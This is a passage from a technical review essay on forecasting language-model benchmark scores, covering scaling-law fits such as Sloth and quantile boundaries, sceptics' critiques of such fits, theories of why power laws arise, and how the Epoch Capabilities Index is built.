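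The test behind these results ended just before the first reasoning models appeared, and the researchers left heavier use of compute at answer time to future work. The general idea has lasted, however. Epoch AI, for instance, reports in its *Impact report 2025* that its Capabilities Index predicts benchmark scores well.

### Models that nobody has trained yet

Ruan's method can predict a model's score on a benchmark only after someone has trained the model and tested it on several others. That is good enough for the designer of a new benchmark, who can estimate the curve from about 12 well-chosen models. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs a forecast before training it. The developer could extrapolate from its own small training runs. Maia Polo and colleagues instead use published scores.

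Their formula, Sloth, describes each model by a few skills. For skill k of a model in family i, it is

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1·ln(s) + β_k2·ln(t) + β_k3·ln(s)·ln(t),

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Only α_ik, the family's efficiency at that skill, differs between families. It absorbs everything particular to a family, such as the quality of its data. The β coefficients are the same for all. Each benchmark score is then an S-curve of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor for guessing.

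Because the families share a slope, a forecaster needs only one model from a family to draw its line, instead of the two or more needed if each family had its own slope. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks by hiding all but the smallest model of a family, fitting the formula to the other families and predicting the hidden models' scores. Sloth often had smaller errors than formulas based on total compute. On some benchmarks, a version with no family-specific constants did almost as well, so it does not always matter who developed the model.

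Sloth can also distinguish models that have the same total compute, because it uses size and training tokens as separate inputs. In the fit, reasoning depends mainly on size, while common-sense knowledge depends on both size and tokens. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, greatly improves instruction following and somewhat lowers reasoning. Sloth therefore puts a base model and its tuned version in different families.

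They then predicted results outside the original benchmarks. They left both versions of Llama 3 70B out of the fit, estimated the model's skills, and used those estimates to predict its score on HumanEval, a programming test, with decent accuracy. They also predicted how much repeated attempts help. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance becomes 65% after ten attempts. Averaged over mathematics problems, this formula gave accurate forecasts for three held-out models.

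The shared slope is a strong assumption. Ruan and colleagues had found that the Phi models and DeepSeek's coding models started to benefit from written reasoning earlier than other families but then improved more slowly with scale. A formula with one slope for all families cannot reproduce that difference in the rate of improvement.

Maia Polo and colleagues also go beyond prediction when they use Sloth to advise how to split a compute budget. For instruction following with a budget of 10^21 FLOP, they recommend a model with 160 million parameters and about a trillion tokens. That is 6,500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the rule from DeepMind's experiments. This advice is sound only if the coefficients measure the effects of size and data, which good forecasts do not establish. Developers often train every size of a family on the same amount of text, as Meta did with Llama 2,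 so comparing models within a family reveals little about the effect of more tokens.

#### Adding a margin of error

In December 2025, several of the same researchers extended the approach in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The paper keeps Sloth's equation for skills but treats each family's efficiencies as random draws from one normal distribution. Its data contain 285 models from 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so a separate constant for each family would be hard to estimate. The common distribution pulls the estimate for a family with a single model towards the average family.

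Their framework produces a prediction interval as well as a single forecast. For example, a forecaster who has scores for the small Qwen 2 models can calculate a range for a larger one on MMLU. The method simulates the new score many times, each time drawing plausible values for the coefficients, for the family's skills given its known scores, and for the random scatter of the new score. The interval covers a chosen percentage of the simulated scores. The scatter follows a beta distribution, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where μ is the expected score and φ is a constant for the benchmark, so scores near the floor or ceiling vary less than those in the middle.

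Such an interval is trustworthy only if a new family resembles the earlier ones. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping, not as a random sample of possible families. A family from a developer with a new training method could fall well outside the interval.

The four approaches differ mainly in what they allow to vary:

| Fit | Predictors | Varies between families | Same for all families |
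|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Total compute | Nothing | Whole curve |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on standard benchmarks | Level and slope of capability against compute | Link from capability to the target task |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Efficiency at each skill | Effect of parameters and tokens on skills; link from skills to scores |
| Cai and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Efficiency at each skill, drawn from a common distribution | As in Sloth, plus the distribution itself |

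### The best score for a given budget

All these formulas predict a typical score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate how high scores can go. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimate the score that only 2% of fine-tuned models exceed (the 98th percentile). They used about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, released from 2022 to 2026.

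The average score at a given level of compute depends on who uploads models. If hobbyists add 100 failed experiments to a set of 100 models with the same compute, the average may fall sharply, but the 98th percentile moves only from about the second-best model to about the fourth-best. The average is the right target for guessing the score of a model picked at random, but a high percentile is more useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune a model competently and wants to know what score the compute budget makes possible.

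The gap between the two can be large. Using Mertens and colleagues' published coefficients, a small developer's model from late 2024 trained with 10^24 FLOP would score about 27% on MMLU-Pro, or a little under 20% after the correction for guessing. Zhang and colleagues estimate a boundary of 56% for the same compute. On the other benchmarks, the boundary ranges from 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 83% for IFEval, a test of instruction following.

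#### Fitting a boundary

Least squares gives an average because errors above and below the line count equally. Quantile regression for the 98th percentile instead adds 0.98 to the loss, the total that the fit minimises, for each point a score lies above the curve, and 0.02 for each point a score lies below it. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.98 per point for every model above it and increases the loss by 0.02 per point for every model below it. These changes balance when 2% of the models are above the curve, so minimising the loss puts the curve at the 98th percentile. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smoothed version of this loss.

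The curve itself is an S in the logarithm of compute,

q(C) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀C)),

where y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. Because the ceiling can be lower than 100%, the curve can level off early on a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve. It fitted the original data about equally well but was slightly less reliable on later models.

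#### Testing the boundary on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the others lasting three months each, through March 2025. They fitted the boundary to the models from one period and calculated the share of the next period's models that fell below it. The coverage error is that share minus the intended 98%. It stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

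This is less precise than it sounds. The share of models below the boundary cannot exceed 100%, so a boundary that is far too high is off by at most two points. If the boundary is too low, an error of two points means that twice as many models beat it as intended. Taking compute into account clearly improves the predictions, but only moderately. A flat boundary that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The loss that the regression minimises, which also reflects the size of the misses, was about a fifth lower for the S-curve than for the flat boundary on later models.

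The researchers also compared the periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so these tests show how stable the boundary was from one period to the next but not whether it would hold for larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the boundary over a longer period, using roughly 2,400 models they evaluated themselves. Many came out after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, some as late as March 2026, and they included new families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight models. On most benchmarks, the best new scores were still below the old boundary. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, where the boundary had already moved during the leaderboard period and rose further among the newer models, mostly at the high end of compute.

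The contrast is even clearer in a separate fit at a fixed model size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with a stable compute boundary, because developers now train models of that size on far more text and so use more compute. Post-training also matters more in mathematics, since base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. An old compute boundary would have been reliable for forecasting scores on knowledge questions, but badly wrong for mathematics.

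Zhang and colleagues write that their method "does not claim compute is the only driver". They treat compute as a convenient quantity for planning and recommend refitting whenever too many models exceed the boundary. They also warn that an uncommon training method could already reach higher scores than the boundary suggests. The boundary could also be too high, since a model that had seen the test questions would tend to score near the top, where it has the most influence on the fit. In a separate check on 90 models, they compared scores on a 2025 mathematics contest with scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after the contest did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

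### Agent forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts for a fixed date, so they can be compared directly with events. They first tested six methods by fitting each to older models and checking it on newer ones. For the forecasts, they chose a two-step method. A straight line predicts the leading models' Elo rating from the release date, and an S-curve then predicts the benchmark score from the rating. The Elo ratings are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Other forecasters skip the rating and extrapolate scores from the date alone.

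At about the same time, 413 people took part in a survey to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes for two of the benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from GitHub. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting solution gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1.

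| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after OpenAI announced o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The 87% is for the best agents, which use software built to get the most out of the model. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% for simple agents with little such help, and the survey has no comparable figure for those.

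On SWE-bench Verified, the formula's prediction was six points too high, about the same as the survey's. Other forecasters also predicted too high a score. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

On RE-Bench, the formula's forecast was far too low, while the survey's median was almost exactly right. The comparison is not quite fair, because the survey counted the best result from any system. Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks* gives the rules, which allowed tools and any technique that improves a model's answers when it is used. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from extra compute at answer time. The survey was less accurate on Cybench, a set of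 professional cybersecurity tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster than the survey's combined forecast.

One forecast was too high and the other too low, though both used the same line from release date to Elo rating. If the only problem had been that general progress was faster or slower than that line, both forecasts should have been too low or both too high. At least one of the links from rating to task must therefore have been wrong, unless the looser rules for RE-Bench account for the whole gap there. A two-step forecast can fail even when its estimate of general capability is correct, if the relationship between that capability and the task changes.

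## The view that fits describe without explaining

The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues missed in opposite directions, and nothing in the formulas showed beforehand which way each would miss. Sceptics think all such fits share this weakness. They accept that the curves match past scores and that some have predicted later ones well, but deny that a match shows what caused the gains or how long the pattern will last.

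### Description, prediction and explanation

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes three uses of a statistical model. A descriptive model summarises data compactly, a predictive model estimates new or future observations, and an explanatory model tests a claim about causes. One regression can serve all three purposes. Mertens and colleagues' compute coefficient of 0.79, for example, supports three different statements:

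- Description: among the 809 models, those with ten times the compute had log-odds about 0.79 higher on average, for a given developer and period.
- Prediction: if a developer's next model has ten times the compute, its log-odds will be about 0.79 higher.
- Explanation: if the developer had trained an existing model with ten times the compute and changed nothing else, its log-odds would have been 0.79 higher.

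A developer who wants to know what more chips alone would achieve needs the causal statement, which concerns a model that doesn't exist. Explaining the rise in scores from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would require knowing what Meta's data and methods would have achieved with OpenAI's compute, and vice versa. Separating data from methods would require more hypothetical models. The regression's scores for these models depend on the assumption that its terms add up in the same way for every model.

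A causally wrong formula can even predict better than the right one. Shmueli shows why by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Forecast error has three sources: noise, which is scatter that no formula can remove; bias, which comes from a formula of the wrong form; and variance, which comes from estimating the formula on a limited sample. A researcher who wants an explanation tries above all to avoid bias, while a forecaster tries to minimize the total error, even if that means accepting some bias. Sloth, for example, uses the same slope for all model families. This is wrong for families that improve with scale at different rates, but estimating a separate slope for a family from only three models could easily give worse forecasts.

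Explanations still need to be tested through predictions, which can be checked against outcomes. Shmueli notes that a causal theory is itself hard to contradict and impossible to confirm.

### The sceptics' argument

The argument starts from the observation that developers choose compute, data and methods together, rather than varying them independently as in an experiment. They usually try many recipes (combinations of architecture, data and training methods) on small models, then spend a large budget only on a recipe that did well, so large models tend to have better recipes. Developers can also withhold a large model that disappoints them.

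Suppose ten times the compute adds 0.4 to a model's benchmark score, measured in log-odds, and a new training recipe adds another 0.4. If every developer introduces a new recipe with each tenfold increase in compute, scores rise by 0.8 each time. A regression on compute alone then finds a slope of 0.8 and fits perfectly. It also forecasts the next generation perfectly, as long as developers keep changing both together. But a developer who increases compute tenfold and keeps the old recipe gets only half the predicted gain. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because compute and recipe would still change together.

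A good fit does not identify the cause of a relationship, and without knowing the cause, nobody can work out when the relationship will end. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI scaling myths* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, writing that "the trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau". Their examples are computer processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and aircraft speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. Chip makers decided that faster clocks cost too much and brought little benefit, and airlines came to care more about fuel than speed. The earlier data gave no sign of either business decision.

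Narayanan and Kapoor also object that scaling laws cover only perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.00, for instance, is a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Users care about what a model can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable regularity in how new abilities appear.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, present this gap as a dilemma. The claim that loss falls as a power of compute is easy to falsify, but they find it uninteresting unless lower loss makes models more capable. The claim that new abilities emerge as loss falls would be important, but its supporters do not say which abilities will emerge or when, so no result could refute it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to register exact predictions in advance and to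 explain why a model of a given size should have a given ability.

Ruan and colleagues had met the first of these requests a month earlier, when they published their formulas for supposedly emergent tasks. Claims about abilities can therefore be precise enough to be proven wrong. But forecasting an ability from other benchmark scores does not explain why a model has it, so the request for an explanation has not been met.

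### What has happened since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor also made guesses about AI's future, several of which are now out of date. They leaned towards thinking that language models can do little beyond what their training data contain, and pointed to poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 still scored only 3% on one such test (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

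They doubted that building bigger models made business sense, but OpenAI then released the larger GPT-4.5, and DeepSeek went from 671 billion parameters in V3 to 1.6 trillion in V4. They expected self-play, where a system learns from material it generates, to bring large gains only in exceptional areas, perhaps including programming. Reasoning models learn by a related kind of trial and error. After these models appeared, the frontier on the broad Epoch Capabilities Index advanced more than twice as fast as models without reasoning did.

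They also saw chief executives' toned-down talk of artificial general intelligence as a possible sign of limits. By November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Executives' statements are still weak evidence, as they were in 2024.

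Their doubts about the supply of training data have held up better. They thought new sources were unlikely to expand it tenfold or more beyond the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion tokens and Qwen3 used 36 trillion, a little over twice as many.

These outcomes do not refute the argument about trendlines, because Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or none. GPT-5 supports their point about fits, because the old relationship between compute and scores stopped holding without warning. The change was towards faster progress, which a sceptic who expected a plateau would not have foreseen either.

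### Experiments within one recipe

Some scaling laws do come from experiments. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams chose the compute for each run, as did Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained one small model design 50 times on 1 to 35 billion tokens. They also trained 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. Because they set the model sizes and token counts, the fall in loss is an effect of scale. Anyone who uses the same recipe with more data can expect the improvement they measured, at least within the tested range.

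Researchers who use "the same recipe" for models of different sizes still retune settings such as the learning rate for each size, since a badly tuned large model would make scale look less useful. They therefore measure the effect of more scale with suitable retuning.

Researchers can also disagree about what an experimental exponent means. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced Kaplan's and Hoffmann's conflicting advice from one set of small models. When they left the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, out of the parameter count, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they included them, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as in Hoffmann's results. They did not need to change the learning-rate schedule, although it may matter more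 for deeper models.

The Chinchilla loss formula is itself only a convenient description. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network on Hoffmann's recovered data and cut the error on held-out points by almost half. When they fitted a separate data curve to each model size, the data exponent β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula uses a single value, 0.37. Theory also gives reason to doubt the formula. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives the effects of model size and of unique data separately, and notes that these derivations do not determine how the two combine.

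### Theories of the power law

An experiment shows that increasing scale lowers the loss, but not why the loss follows a power law. Several theories derive the power law from a mechanism.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses geometry to explain why loss falls as a power law. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as lighting and angle. If there are d such ways, the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A network learns the answers at its training points and fills in the gaps between them. With D points, the typical gap is proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. If the network fills the gaps with straight pieces, its error is proportional to the square of the gap. The loss, which is the squared error, therefore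 falls as D^(−4/d). Extra parameters have a similar effect, because they let the network divide the surface more finely.

To test this, they trained networks to imitate another network whose number of inputs they controlled. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The relationship was less clear on real image collections. Merging an image set's labels into broader categories had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding noise to the images had a strong effect, as one would expect if the exponent depends on the structure of the inputs.

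Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead. They assume that knowledge comes in separate units, such as a fact or a method of addition, and that a model either has a unit or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. Let p_k be the share of predictions that require the k-th most common skill, and suppose that

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

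The loss on a prediction is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L = a·(p₁ + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The remaining sum is roughly proportional to the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. The excess loss is therefore

L − a ∝ n^−α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. The n-th skill appears in about D·p_n of D examples, so the last skill learned satisfies D·p_n = τ. This gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

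In this theory, a smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, and the networks learned each task suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is much weaker. For six models in the open Pythia family, they measured α = 0.083, so the frequencies of skills should fall with an exponent of 1.083. They then grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by the skill they seemed to rely on, and the group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24. They put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more. Even 0.2 allows values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the result would also have been consistent with very different scaling laws.

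The measured exponent of 0.083 is also doubtful, because the fit leaves out the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including this loss nearly doubles the exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill theory predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

### Tests of the theories on language

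A power law in the loss does not show which theory is right. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks had any power-law structure. The loss still fell as a power of both model size and amount of data, and power laws fitted it much better than exponential curves did. A scaling law can therefore arise without skills whose frequencies follow a power law, though such skills may also produce one.

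Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose a mechanism that depends much less on frequencies. A language model represents more concepts than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. The typical squared overlap falls as 1/m for vectors with m dimensions, and in a simplified model the loss fell at that rate for a wide range of concept frequencies. In four families of open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the expected 1. They infer that widening models further is becoming inefficient, and that depth will matter more above about 70 billion parameters. If the inference is right, a theory can be used to predict a limit that the loss curve alone does not show, which sceptics find missing in fits. They have not tested the inference at that size.

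A stricter test is to predict an exponent from the text and then compare it with the measured one. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could do this for modern language models. Their theory uses two properties of a text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its minimum as n^−γ. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can learn from a token n places back only if the correlation exceeds the noise, so its useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that length for n in n^−γ gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

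For a collection of short stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of models trained on these texts. This supports the theory more strongly than a good fit would, because nobody adjusted the predicted exponents to match the curves. However, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though several types of network gave similar values. They also tested useful contexts of only a few dozen tokens, and the theory covers cases where data is the limit, rather than model size or compute.

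Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens. It typically stayed flat, dropped over a short period and levelled off again. The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in when they occurred. Many came early and progressively fewer came later, roughly following a power law. When the researchers replaced each drop with the average drop but kept its timing, they still reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. Treating each token as having one drop is a simplification, because Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens improve at several model sizes.

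They then found texts with many tokens that a model of 290 million parameters would normally learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and gave it more of those texts from step 2,000 onwards. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mix. This is good causal evidence that the timing matters, but it does not settle why learning times follow a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) leaves a similar gap, because it derives scaling laws from a power law in the entropy of text without explaining that power law.

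### From loss to benchmark scores

These experiments and theories answer the sceptics about the loss of models trained with one recipe, but the disputed regressions compare benchmark scores across many recipes. Explaining why GPT-4.5 beat Llama 2 70B would also require knowing how the change of recipe affected performance and how a lower loss leads to correct answers. Post-training complicates both questions. The theories concern learning from a fixed body of data, whereas much of the progress since late 2024 came from training models to reason.

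Some of the theories give reason to doubt a pooled regression. Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for stories and encyclopedia articles, and Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent changes with the data. If the effect of scale depends on the training data, developers with different data should have different slopes, but Mertens and colleagues fit one compute slope for all of them. That slope may be a useful average, but it need not be the effect of compute for any particular developer.

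The skill theory could in principle connect loss to benchmark scores. Scores should jump when models learn the skill if a question depends on only one, and rise gradually if it depends on many. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. Outsiders can rarely do that for frontier models, because developers seldom publish the text.

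In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing such ideas across training recipes. They tested nine models from four families on 91 simple tasks, at about 20 points during each model's training. The tasks included copying words, recalling capitals and combining operations, such as translating a word and reversing its letters. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. Models usually learned combined tasks after their components.

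The models learned tasks in a similar order only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, and not when they used a fraction of each model's own best score. The models also learned the same task at different points in training. A forecaster could use the shared order to guess which of two skills will appear first, but not how much compute either will take.

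## Whether one capability lies behind the scores

The models that Liu and colleagues tested learned tasks in a similar order, as one would expect if a single ability lay behind most scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on that assumption to give each model a single number. Conclusions drawn from the ECI depend on how much information that number leaves out and on whether a one-point difference means the same at every level.

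### How overlapping scores produce one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product. Most benchmarks saturate so quickly that no single one can compare models released several years apart. The researchers therefore link many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Their formula is

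score = σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α·(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and the function σ converts log-odds into a score. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests.

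Suppose that three invented models have taken two invented benchmarks, with some scores missing:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | not tested |
| B | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| C | not tested | 73.1% |

Assume for now that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the easy one at 0. Model A's score of 50% means log-odds of 0, so its capability is 0. Model B's 88.1% means log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard benchmark, model B's log-odds are −1, so the benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above model B's capability. Model C's log-odds there are +1, so its capability is 4. Models A and C have no test in common, but model B's two scores let us place them on the same scale. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are 4.7% for model A on the hard benchmark and 98.2% for model C on the easy one.

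The slopes are usually unknown too, and estimating them requires more models to have taken both benchmarks. If model C also took the easy benchmark and scored 98.2%, the hard benchmark's slope would be 1, as assumed. If model C scored 95.3%, its capability would be 3 instead of 4, and the hard benchmark would need a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5 to fit the other scores. Scoring three percentage points lower near the top of an easy test would therefore halve the estimated gap between models B and C.

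Real slopes vary by more than that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model's ECI score has to rise by about 35 points to take it from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 5 and dividing every slope by 5 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. For the published index, Epoch AI's *Introducing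 the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. If models A and C were these two anchors, model B would get 140 and the hard benchmark 145. GPT-5 is therefore not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because other anchors would give a different percentage.

The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. The current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average of these values and an interval that contains 90% of them.

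Like the framework of Cai and colleagues, the Bayesian version gives each benchmark its own amount of scatter, which shrinks towards the ends of the scale. If scores typically differ from the curve by 10 points where the expected score is 50%, they differ by 6 points where it is 90%. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of its position in the index. Epoch AI fixed the values of the two anchor models, so these have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals are correct only if the formula is correct, so they do not cover the possibility that describing a model's capability takes more than one number.

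### What the formula takes for granted

If a single number represents each model's capability, the model with the higher number has the higher expected score on every benchmark, and two models can swap places between benchmarks only by chance. Real models, however, swap places in a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that developers specialise. The single number still predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average R-squared between predicted and actual scores was 0.81.

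The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which had an R-squared of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve, so the scores were not enough to determine which shape was right. They suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which nearly all models still scored close to zero.

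A further assumption is that scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. Skipping hard benchmarks for weak models does little harm, because the formula can estimate a weak model's capability from easier ones. Selective reporting does more harm if developers publish only a model's favorable results. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers had reported with benchmarks that none of them had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, slightly less than the 0.14 gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The difference was not statistically significant, so the test did not establish a bias, but it could not rule out a small one.

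Some scores are missing because the model cannot take the test, such as a text-only model on a benchmark of images. Being unable to process images is a limitation for many uses, even if leaving the score out seems fair.

The index treats each benchmark as a single item, whereas item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues chose whole-benchmark scores because those answers are often unavailable. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the data would be the same.

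### Shared ability or shared progress

Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, but this does not prove that one ability causes them. Suppose that programming and image recognition were entirely separate skills and that developers improved both every year. The two scores would be strongly correlated across several years of models, and an analysis would find a single dominant factor, even though the correlation would vanish among models released in the same month.

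In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how well release dates explain the dominant factor. The data come from a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests all models in the same way. The main analysis uses the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear more than once.

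Zhu used factor analysis, which splits the variation in each benchmark's scores into a part specific to that benchmark and a part it shares with others. It attributes the shared part, called common variance, to a few unobserved factors. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues used, does not separate the two parts. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the real data with random numbers. The first factor captured far more variation than chance would produce (an eigenvalue of 9.53, against a cut-off of 1.79), but the second fell below its cut-off (0.91 against 1.57), so by this rule there is one factor.

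Zhu fitted three factors to measure how dominant the leading one was, since a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The leading factor accounted for 74.5%. Release date explained about half the variance in models' scores on that factor (R-squared of 0.505). When Zhu regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals, the leading factor's share fell to 59.6%.

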